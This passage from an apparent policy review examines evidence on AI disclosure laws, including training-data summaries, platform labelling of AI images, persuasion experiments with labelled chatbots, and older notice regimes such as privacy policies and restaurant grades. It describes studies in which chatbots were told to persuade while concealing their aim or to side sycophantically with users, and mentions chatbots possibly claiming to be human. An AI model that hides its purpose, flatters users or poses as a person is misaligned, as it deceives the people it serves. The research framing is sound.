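| The sources or owners of the data | OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Which websites, publishers or partners |
| Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Google says that datasets "may include" such material | Whether the data behind any one product do |
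| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Google says it uses protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law" | Which data it has a licence for |
| Whether the data include personal information | Google says some include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information"; OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information | Which of the two kinds Google means, and how much OpenAI leaves in |
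| Whether the developer used synthetic data | OpenAI says yes | How much |

Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, so customers can't use it to choose between them. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. It tries to answer every item on the statute's list and gives some information about how the company obtained and processed its data. Shen and colleagues describe xAI's lawsuit to block the law but mention no summary from the company. The judge left the law in force, so the lawsuit doesn't excuse xAI from posting one.

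It is unclear whether the vaguer answers break the law. OpenAI's list of source types may be enough for the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires. Google's statement that its data "may include" protected material is more doubtful, because the statute requires developers to say whether the data do include it. No court appears to have ruled on how much detail a summary needs.

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws like this one, and the summaries illustrate all of them. One is the specification gap, the difference between a law's aim and the information it requires. A novelist may want to know whether a particular book is in the training data, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer such questions. A developer could respond to every item in AB 2013 fully and honestly without giving the novelist that answer.

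AB 2013 names no enforcer, so the attorney general would have to sue under the state's unfair-competition law, for penalties of up to $2,500 a violation. A private plaintiff could sue too, but would have to show that the missing disclosure caused a financial loss, and could win only a court order or the return of money. Shen and colleagues point out that both risks are smaller than the risk of copyright and privacy claims that a fuller summary might invite.

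Checking whether a summary is accurate would be harder still. An outsider can't prove that a dataset was free of copyrighted books by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a book without reproducing it. A model can also produce a passage that was not in its training data by stitching fragments together. American food labels show why accuracy needs checking. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products had the wrong vitamin A and C content on their labels. A count of labels would have missed this. Nobody has yet tested the AI summaries for accuracy in the same way.

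The impact gap is the gap between disclosure and any real change in what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three summaries is specific enough to change how companies train their models. They base this on reading the documents and did not measure developers' behavior before and after the law.

### Labels on AI-made images and videos

Several parties can be responsible for labelling an AI-made video, including the developer of the generator, the person who posts the video and the platform that shows it. A missing label may mean that one of them broke the law, or that none did.

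The earliest count covers developers. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) tested 50 image generators and found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19 (38 per cent) and a visible one in the output of nine (18 per cent). Nearly all of the ten companies that ran both their own model and their own product added a machine-readable mark, but only two added a visible one. The EU's marking rule did not apply until August 2026, so these figures reflect voluntary marking.

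California's AI Transparency Act required companies to offer free detection tools by 2 August 2026. Ten days later, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published the results of a search for these tools with the human-rights group WITNESS. Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. Compliance Week reported that some companies were not following the law.

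This comes closer to showing that companies broke the law than the hiring studies do, because the law requires the tool to be public, so a search can show fairly well that a company has none. It is still unclear whether the law covers some companies, and Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* calls the number that must comply "a little fuzzy". Users can't sue to settle the question because the act has no private right of action, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms.

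Other researchers have tested whether platforms label AI content when someone uploads it. They made the files themselves, so they knew that every one should count as AI-made. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (October 2025) reports that five platforms labelled 169 of 516 test posts, or about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test on 21 September 2026, with 17 files from ten generators.

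| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The rates seem to have risen, but the tests are too different to show by how much. Instagram's jump may reflect better detection or a different mix of files. In March, Meta's own generator did not seem to be adding the standard metadata that platforms look for, and Meta's images were a larger part of that test. The September samples are also tiny. YouTube labelled five of eight uploads, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent. In March, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*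 by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, it missed the one OpenAI video it received.

Of the 17 files in the September test, 15 carried marks that free checking tools could read, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts they could and found that the platforms had stripped out most of the original marks, although signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can read generally survived. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with much less to detect.

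Few of these failures are likely to be illegal. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers and deployers, not to platforms that merely host a file. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels as one optional method. California's requirement that large platforms show a file's origin data has not yet taken effect. The upload tests best measure whether platforms keep their own public promises.

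Rijsbosch and colleagues instead studied posts that ordinary users see. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 they had found by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such deepfakes could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

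Rijsbosch and colleagues say they did not assess legal compliance. Some of the posts dated from 2023, long before any duty to label them. Many of the people who posted them may have been private individuals, whom the AI Act exempts. A few posts had a watermark or caption inside the picture, which might satisfy the law without any platform label. Removed posts could not appear in the sample, so the results don't reflect a platform's deletion of harmful deepfakes.

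The examiners probably missed some deepfakes. They counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs, and five posts they had marked "unclear" or free of such signs had an AI label from the platform. If they missed mostly convincing fakes without labels, the real labelling rate is lower than a third.

Labels can also be hard to see. Across the full set of posts, only 60 per cent of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and the rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. An earlier audit by AI Forensics, a European research group, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and on three of the 13 AI posts (23 per cent) in Instagram's.

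American political advertising shows a similar pattern, and violations are similarly hard to count. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month. This figure does not measure violations, because state labelling rules differ widely. In Florida, for example, a campaign could legally use AI to draw a sunrise behind its candidate without disclosing it. To count violations, someone would have to check each video against the law of the state where it ran.

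### Chatbots and personalised prices

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of chatbot notices or of New York's one-sentence price notice, although both kinds of law have been in force for some time. A tester could count the online shops that display the price notice, but would struggle to tell which shops have to, because that depends on how they set prices, which happens on their own servers. The tester could log in as two different customers and compare prices, but a difference might come from stock levels or the time of day, and identical prices might still be based on personal data.

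Chatbots look easier to test, especially in Utah, where a business must disclose the AI if a customer clearly asks. A researcher could ask "Am I talking to a person?" in several hundred customer-service chats and record the answers. "No, I'm an AI assistant" would count as compliance. "Yes, I'm Anna from the bookings team" could come from a human employee or from a chatbot breaking the law, and the transcript alone might not show which. The researcher could look for clues, such as instant replies at three in the morning. An investigator with the power to demand records could ask the company who was working that night.

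## What AI notices do to the people who read them

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI notice by showing it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. In recent experiments, most people who saw a prominent AI label remembered and believed it, but a message or chatbot still changed their minds about as much as it would have without the label. Labels have had clearer effects on whether people believe a picture and whether they trust someone who used AI.

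### Whether people see and understand the notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent notice. In late July 2026, a week before the EU's chatbot rule took effect, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8 per cent of them later remembered the label. But 29.5 per cent of the people who saw no label also said they remembered one, so recall probably overstates how many people notice a label.

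Smaller notices are easier to miss. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), some participants said they had at first missed a small banner under pictures in mock social media posts. In a study for a political consultants' foundation, many viewers missed a disclaimer on a campaign ad when it appeared in small type, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. People scrolling through a real feed are likely to miss more notices.

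A notice's wording affects what people learn from it. Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people mock political ads with either Michigan's required label or Florida's. Michigan's label describes a video "manipulated by technical means" and doesn't mention AI. Brennen explains in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that people who saw this label generally guessed that the video had been edited in ordinary ways, as did people who saw no label.

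Readers can also take a label to mean more than it does. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people doubted accurate headlines labelled "AI-generated", partly because they assumed that no human had been involved, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

### Whether a label makes a message less persuasive

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote it, told another that a human policy expert did, and didn't tell the third who wrote it. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

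The AI label made no measurable difference. Its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed that AI had written the message, so disbelief can't explain the result. But the label described an "expert" model, which may have reassured readers more than a label saying only "AI-generated" would, and the data are from 2024.

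Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a bare AI label in a live conversation with a bot. The bot argued for one of 60 policies and was told to persuade with facts and hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label. A third group saw the label together with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

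The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 to 99 per cent said they had been talking to an AI. This also limits what the result implies for chatbot laws, because the rules in Maine and the EU exist for people who would otherwise be fooled, and the sample contained almost none.

Evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people think they are talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether people took it for an AI or a human. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 participants. Their chatbot weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human.

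Older studies often found a larger penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. But a person can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of political content don't reliably predict how much it changes attitudes, so they measured people's views before and after.

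Research on selling has moved in the same direction. In 2019 Luo and colleagues found that customers bought much less from a sales chatbot that identified itself at the start. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a later meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found AI and human agents equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, and AI weaker only at changing intentions. The meta-analysis is indirect evidence, because it compared AI with people, not disclosed AI with undisclosed AI.

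More explicit warnings have not reliably protected people from flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Two stronger banners warned that the bot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

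The stronger banners reduced trust in the bot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. But the banners did not reliably make readers less certain of being in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, because the confidence interval for the simpler warning's effect on certainty reaches 0.19, and Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having.

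The difference between these two experiments may lie in whose interests the bot served. People who learned that a campaign was trying to influence them had an outsider to resist, whereas the flattering bot agreed with what its users already wanted to believe.

### "Made by AI" and "misleading"

Labels have more effect on whether people believe a picture. In two experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with genuine news photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no labels.

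| Experiment | Label | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Same | "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Fell |
| Same | "False" | −0.23 | Fell |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | −0.27 | Not measured |
| Same | "Misleading" | −0.28 | Not measured |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 to about the 39th. In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues found a larger fall, 0.34, with a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

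The German study found little difference between its two labels, but the explanatory text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the picture, so both groups learned about the AI and only one received the extra warning. Wittenberg and colleagues separated the two ideas more cleanly. They found that a plain AI label lowered belief without making people significantly less willing to share, "like" or comment on the post. People rated it much more useful than "Misleading" for understanding how the picture was made.

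AI labels also make people less likely to believe true information. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels reduced belief in posts, and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Most such studies recruit volunteers from online panels, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults and found that people thought an article was less accurate when it was labelled.

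In an experiment with more than 400 people, disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible, according to The Debrief. By contrast, *It Works When It Works* describes experiments on political images in which labels changed who people thought had made an image but not whether they believed what it showed.

A "misleading" label could avoid penalising true posts, but someone would first have to decide which posts are misleading. Because that decision is a judgement rather than a plain fact, American free-speech law makes it easier for legislators to require an AI label, even though an AI label gives less information about whether a post is true.

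### The penalty for disclosure and the reason to hide

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on tasks ranging from communications to art, with more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

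Because disclosing AI use can lose business, companies have a reason to hide it if they expect nobody to find out. For example, a hypothetical design studio expects to lose $10,000 of business if it discloses its AI use and $20,000 if someone exposes it. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. A $1,000 fine, the penalty for a first violation of New York's synthetic-performer law, raises the cost of exposure to $21,000 but lowers that threshold only to about 48 per cent. The real chance of exposure is probably far lower, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a missing notice breaks the law.

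Companies can also disclose as little as possible. Steam, an online games shop, requires developers to disclose their use of generative AI. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of Steam reviews, developers complain that the label alone attracts bad reviews, and some play down how much AI they used. A developer might admit to AI audio while players can see AI artefacts in the artwork. Developers get no credit for such partial disclosure.

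More detailed AI notices in news can help readers but hurt publishers. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of disclosures that covered a newsroom's AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they preferred the detail, and more of them checked sources, but they reported less trust and fewer subscribed. A publisher that knew this would have good reason to choose the shortest notice the law allows.

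Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when they knew AI had been involved. Many of them already favoured disclosure, and when they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for suspicious phrasing instead of judging the science. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the evidence for a trust penalty comes from American, Dutch and British samples, and that in advertising the effect went both ways.

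AI notices may affect what people do less than they affect the trust people report. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real news article with either the original photograph or a closely matched AI image, then invited them to sign up for the publisher's newsletter. Some versions carried a credit or an AI label. The sign-up rate was 36.5 per cent with the unlabelled photograph and between 37.0 and 39.3 per cent in the other three groups, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

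Readers who believed the image was AI-made were about ten points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. However, the researchers did not assign that belief at random, and readers who already disliked the publisher may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2 per cent said AI had made it. Adding the photographer's credit lowered this only to 42.9 per cent.

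TikTok posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, an account of a Journal of Consumer Research study by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications.

### Unlabelled pictures and political ads

If some AI images carry labels, people may assume that unlabelled images are genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each participant in the labelled groups six AI images, only three of which had labels. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher for authenticity on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels lowered the ratings of labelled fakes by about 0.091, nearly five times as much.

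By a rough calculation, if the 0.019 applied to every unlabelled fake, the side effect would cancel the benefit when there were about five unlabelled fakes for each labelled one. Platforms would have to label fewer than about one in six fakes, which is half the share of labelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many fakes carry labels, which the experiment did not test. It may also be too pessimistic, because most of the increase in the German experiment seemed to come from real photographs, where more belief is welcome, and the increase for unlabelled fakes was not statistically significant.

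*It Works When It Works* offers an explanation for these small overall effects. Seeing labelled images made people more likely to think unlabelled AI images were human-made, but also more sceptical in general, and the two reactions nearly cancelled out. Explaining the labelling policy may not prevent the first reaction. In earlier research on fact-checking labels, unlabelled items gained credibility even when researchers told participants how the labelling worked, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

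An AI label on a political ad can hurt the candidate who paid for it. Brennen's team showed ads for fictional candidates in county elections to about 1,000 people, according to Engadget. Viewers rated the attacker and the target of an unlabelled attack ad about equally, but adding a label lowered the attacker's rating and left the target's unchanged. The effects were small, partly because many people didn't notice the labels. Viewers gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party or with no party, but not to candidates from the opposing party, whom they already rated poorly. Brennen thinks this could matter more than it seems, because campaigns rely on ads to mobilise their own supporters and raise money.

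A label can also hurt an honest campaign. The consultants' foundation made two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without AI, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. The disclaimer sharply lowered approval, even for the ad that used no AI. Consultants have an interest in weaker labelling rules, but Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect for accurate headlines.

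The penalty gives campaigns a reason to avoid AI or to use it without a label. Most consultants seem to think that omitting the label is wrong. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which only 20 per cent of Republican consultants and 11 per cent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI and not disclose it. Yet most of the AI-assisted political videos that the Wesleyan Media Project found in 2026 carried no disclosure.

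### Companion chatbots

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and public health, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that regular reminders like those New York and California require from companion chatbots may not work and could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A person with nobody else to confide in may already know that the companion is software, so repeated notices might add no information but keep drawing attention to the lack of human company.

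Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment. According to Michigan State University (2026), they accept that reminders could help in some settings if companies word and time them carefully, and they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence.

The existing experiments address this question only indirectly. The plain AI banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not change how much people felt understood and cared for, or how likely they were to use the bot again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label did not make people feel colder towards their bot. But each participant had only one conversation, and neither team measured loneliness or distress. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label weakens the effect. A reminder that reduces that comfort might protect a teenager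 who is withdrawing from friends but hurt a housebound widower who has no friends.

A better test would randomly assign regular users of a companion chatbot to get reminders or not for several months, then compare the two groups' distress, dependence on the bot and time spent with other people. A law that requires reminders for every user makes this harder, because it leaves no comparison group in that state.

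### The right to know

Most of these results would not trouble some supporters of notice laws, who argue, as Oakland Privacy did about California's training-data law, that the public is entitled to the information. People decide what to confide and how much attention to give partly based on who they think is listening. A company that lets them think a machine is a person interferes with that decision, even if they would have carried on anyway. Similarly, telling a patient the risks of an operation is worthwhile even if the patient goes ahead. Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels may help people choose what to read, which their experiment did not measure.

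On this view, a notice succeeds if people end up with a true belief about what they are dealing with. Labels on text do well by that standard. When Gallegos and colleagues showed readers an AI-written message without naming an author, only 31 per cent thought AI had written it, while 39 per cent thought a human had. With an AI label, 94.6 per cent correctly believed AI had written it. Labels on chatbots add little where nearly everyone already knows they are talking to AI. False labels change beliefs as effectively as true ones. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people see less human involvement in images whether or not AI had made them.

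The argument supports only notices that people see, and it doesn't show that a notice protects anyone from harm. It may also require more disclosure than current laws do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose. If so, a voter who should be told that a campaign's chatbot is software has an equally strong claim to know who is behind it and what they want. The EU requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but that regulation doesn't govern chatbots.

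## What older notice laws achieved

Researchers have had decades to study the disclosure laws that companies faced before AI. These laws changed companies most clearly when the notice contained a number that managers wanted to lower and could lower. They had the least effect when each reader had to study a long text alone. Some famous successes, including the restaurant grades that Fung and colleagues held up as a model, rest on weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

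### Privacy policies and the cost of reading them

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, based its approach to online privacy on principles from the 1970s, when several countries worried about credit databases on mainframe computers. The principles held that companies should give notice of what they do with data, offer a choice, let people see their own records, keep the records secure and provide redress. But the FTC feared that legislation would stifle a young industry. Except for children's data, which Congress protected by law in 1998, it relied on companies to publish privacy policies voluntarily and on customers to favour the sites with the best ones. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) explains how this made "notice and choice" the American approach to online privacy.

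A 1998 report for the FTC found that 92 per cent of commercial websites collected data but only 14 per cent gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. The number of sites with a policy then rose year after year, so by that measure the approach was working.

McDonald and Cranor calculated how long it would take customers to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. The typical policy on 75 popular websites had about 2,500 words, which takes an average reader ten minutes. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year.

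1,462 × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours

McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policies of the sites a person visits would take 244 hours a year. That is 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. Comparing the policies of rival sites would take longer. The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because they had only weekly and monthly counts and had to extrapolate to a year. Halving that number would still leave 122 hours, or about three working weeks. Skimming would still take about 154 hours a year, based on a test in which 212 people took about six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy.

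"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" valued the time Americans would spend reading the policies at $781 billion a year, compared with online advertising revenue of about $21 billion in 2007. Nearly four-fifths of the $781 billion comes from valuing time at work at twice the average wage, so the paper's estimate of hours is more reliable than its dollar figure.

People do not spend the time needed to read privacy policies. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. Everyone saw the terms of service, but 98 per cent missed the clauses under which NameDrop would share their data with the National Security Agency and their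 employers and take their first-born child as payment. The participants had little at stake in a site they had just heard of, but people probably join most real sites in much the same frame of mind.

Almost no one reads privacy policies, so they usually fail at the first step. The few people who do read them often have no alternative site to switch to. McDonald and Cranor point out that a shopper can compare three bookshops, but nothing can directly replace a site like Wikipedia.

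The FTC hoped that people could rely on shortcuts instead of reading privacy policies. Private organisations such as TRUSTe began to certify websites with a privacy seal, but one study found that sites with the TRUSTe seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it. Engineers also designed a machine-readable format for privacy policies so that a browser could check a site's policy against its user's preferences. Popular browsers supported the format, but most users never learned that it existed.

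### What the FTC did with broken promises

Privacy policies had more effect as evidence against the companies that published them. Companies did not have to publish one, but once they did, the FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, which federal law forbids. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misrepresenting why it collected its members' personal information. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

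This method depends on what companies choose to promise. A site that tells visitors it "may share information with partners" can do almost anything with their data without deceiving them. The FTC worked around this limit in its 2005 case against CartManager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online shops and secretly rented out the shops' customer lists. CartManager had no privacy policy to violate, so the agency argued that the company had acted unfairly by breaking the shops' promises to their customers.

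The same weakness applies to California's frontier-model law, SB 53, which holds developers to their own published promises.

Europe added substantive rules in May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Companies must explain how they use personal data and have a legal ground for using it, and they face large fines for violations. Degeling, Utz and colleagues tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU that year. By late May, 84.5 per cent had a privacy policy and 62.1 per cent displayed a cookie notice, considerably more than in January.

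Changes in data practices did not last as long as changes in paperwork. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect, but total use had recovered by the end of 2018. The decline persisted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that enforcement mattered more than the new notices, although the study could not separate their effects.

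California's privacy law, in force since 2020, requires businesses to disclose what they collect and lets customers stop the sale of their data. It did not standardise the disclosures, and Shen and colleagues report that critics called them "functionally useless".

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's board of supervisors voted unanimously to require restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had visited for years, but few diners knew the results.

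In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants before and after hygiene grade cards appeared in Los Angeles County in January 1998. They credited the cards with raising scores by about 5 per cent. Before 1998 a restaurant's score did not affect its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

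Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, their restaurants received the same cards but could choose whether to display them, and hygiene there improved almost as much as where display was mandatory. The standard format may have mattered more than compulsion, or, as Jin and Leslie warn, owners may have expected the rule to reach them soon.

Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a B cost an owner money. Jin and Leslie used hospital records to rule this out. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions from New York to South Korea have since introduced restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found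 that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the result but showed that the cards probably did not cause it. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the years before the cards, and admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so it included the fall but not the peak. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect when they applied the method to other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading.

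The original method also compared food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, and assumed that the two followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions. With the other southern counties as the comparison, correcting this changed the estimate from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent (−0.28 to 0.02 on a logarithmic scale). With the whole of the rest of California as the comparison, a smaller fall remained until Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of bacterial food poisoning.

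This doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. Admissions for food poisoning fluctuate so much that a real fall of 20 per cent would be hard to detect, as Ho and colleagues learned while planning a trial in Seattle. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that scores had not risen just because inspectors were lenient, and that evidence no longer holds. The best-known success of disclosure still shows that diners used the grades and that restaurants received better ones, but it no longer shows that anyone avoided food poisoning.

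Grading also takes up inspectors' time. New York City allocated $3.2 million to grading, which increased its food-safety budget by about 19 per cent. An earlier study by Ho found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

### Data-breach notices

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws requiring organisations to notify people whose personal data had leaked. A basic law of this kind is notice-only, because a company can comply by sending letters without improving its security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes how such a law might still lead companies to improve their security, to protect their reputation and sales or to avoid lawsuits. People who receive the letters may also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit.

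Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used FTC data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined which parts of the laws had an effect.

Colorado, for example, adopted its law in 2006, and its identity-theft reports fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people that year to 89.0 in 2007. In New Mexico, which did not yet have a law, they rose from 83.0 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by the same 4.5, to 97.0, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people. One neighbouring state is a poor guide, so for the study's estimates Kesari compared each state with a "synthetic" version of it, an average of states without the provision, weighted to closely match the state's earlier figures.

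| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports per 100,000 people | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A state's first breach law | −4.50 | −5.55 |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58 |
| Company must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71 |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −7.88 | −9.32 |
| Private right of action | −3.66 | −3.40 |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +5.15 | +4.91 |

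Laws that also cover stolen encrypted data, for instance when the thief has the key, were followed by a fall of about 10 per cent.

Notifying regulators or credit agencies seems to help more than notifying only the victim. Kesari attributes this to the agencies' greater knowledge and resources, though the method can't show what they did with the information. The increase in the last row is surprising, because stricter reporting should make it harder to hide a damaging breach. It may be that people who receive many trivial warnings stop reacting to serious ones. Kesari found little evidence that the extra notices had simply prompted more people to file reports.

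These figures count reports of identity theft, not thefts, and they are averages. Reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states gave victims the right to sue. There is no good evidence that the laws made breaches rarer or smaller, and *Sound and Fury* calls whether the laws work "far from settled". If they do reduce identity theft, it may be because people and institutions limit the damage after a breach, not because companies guard their data better.

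### Toxic releases

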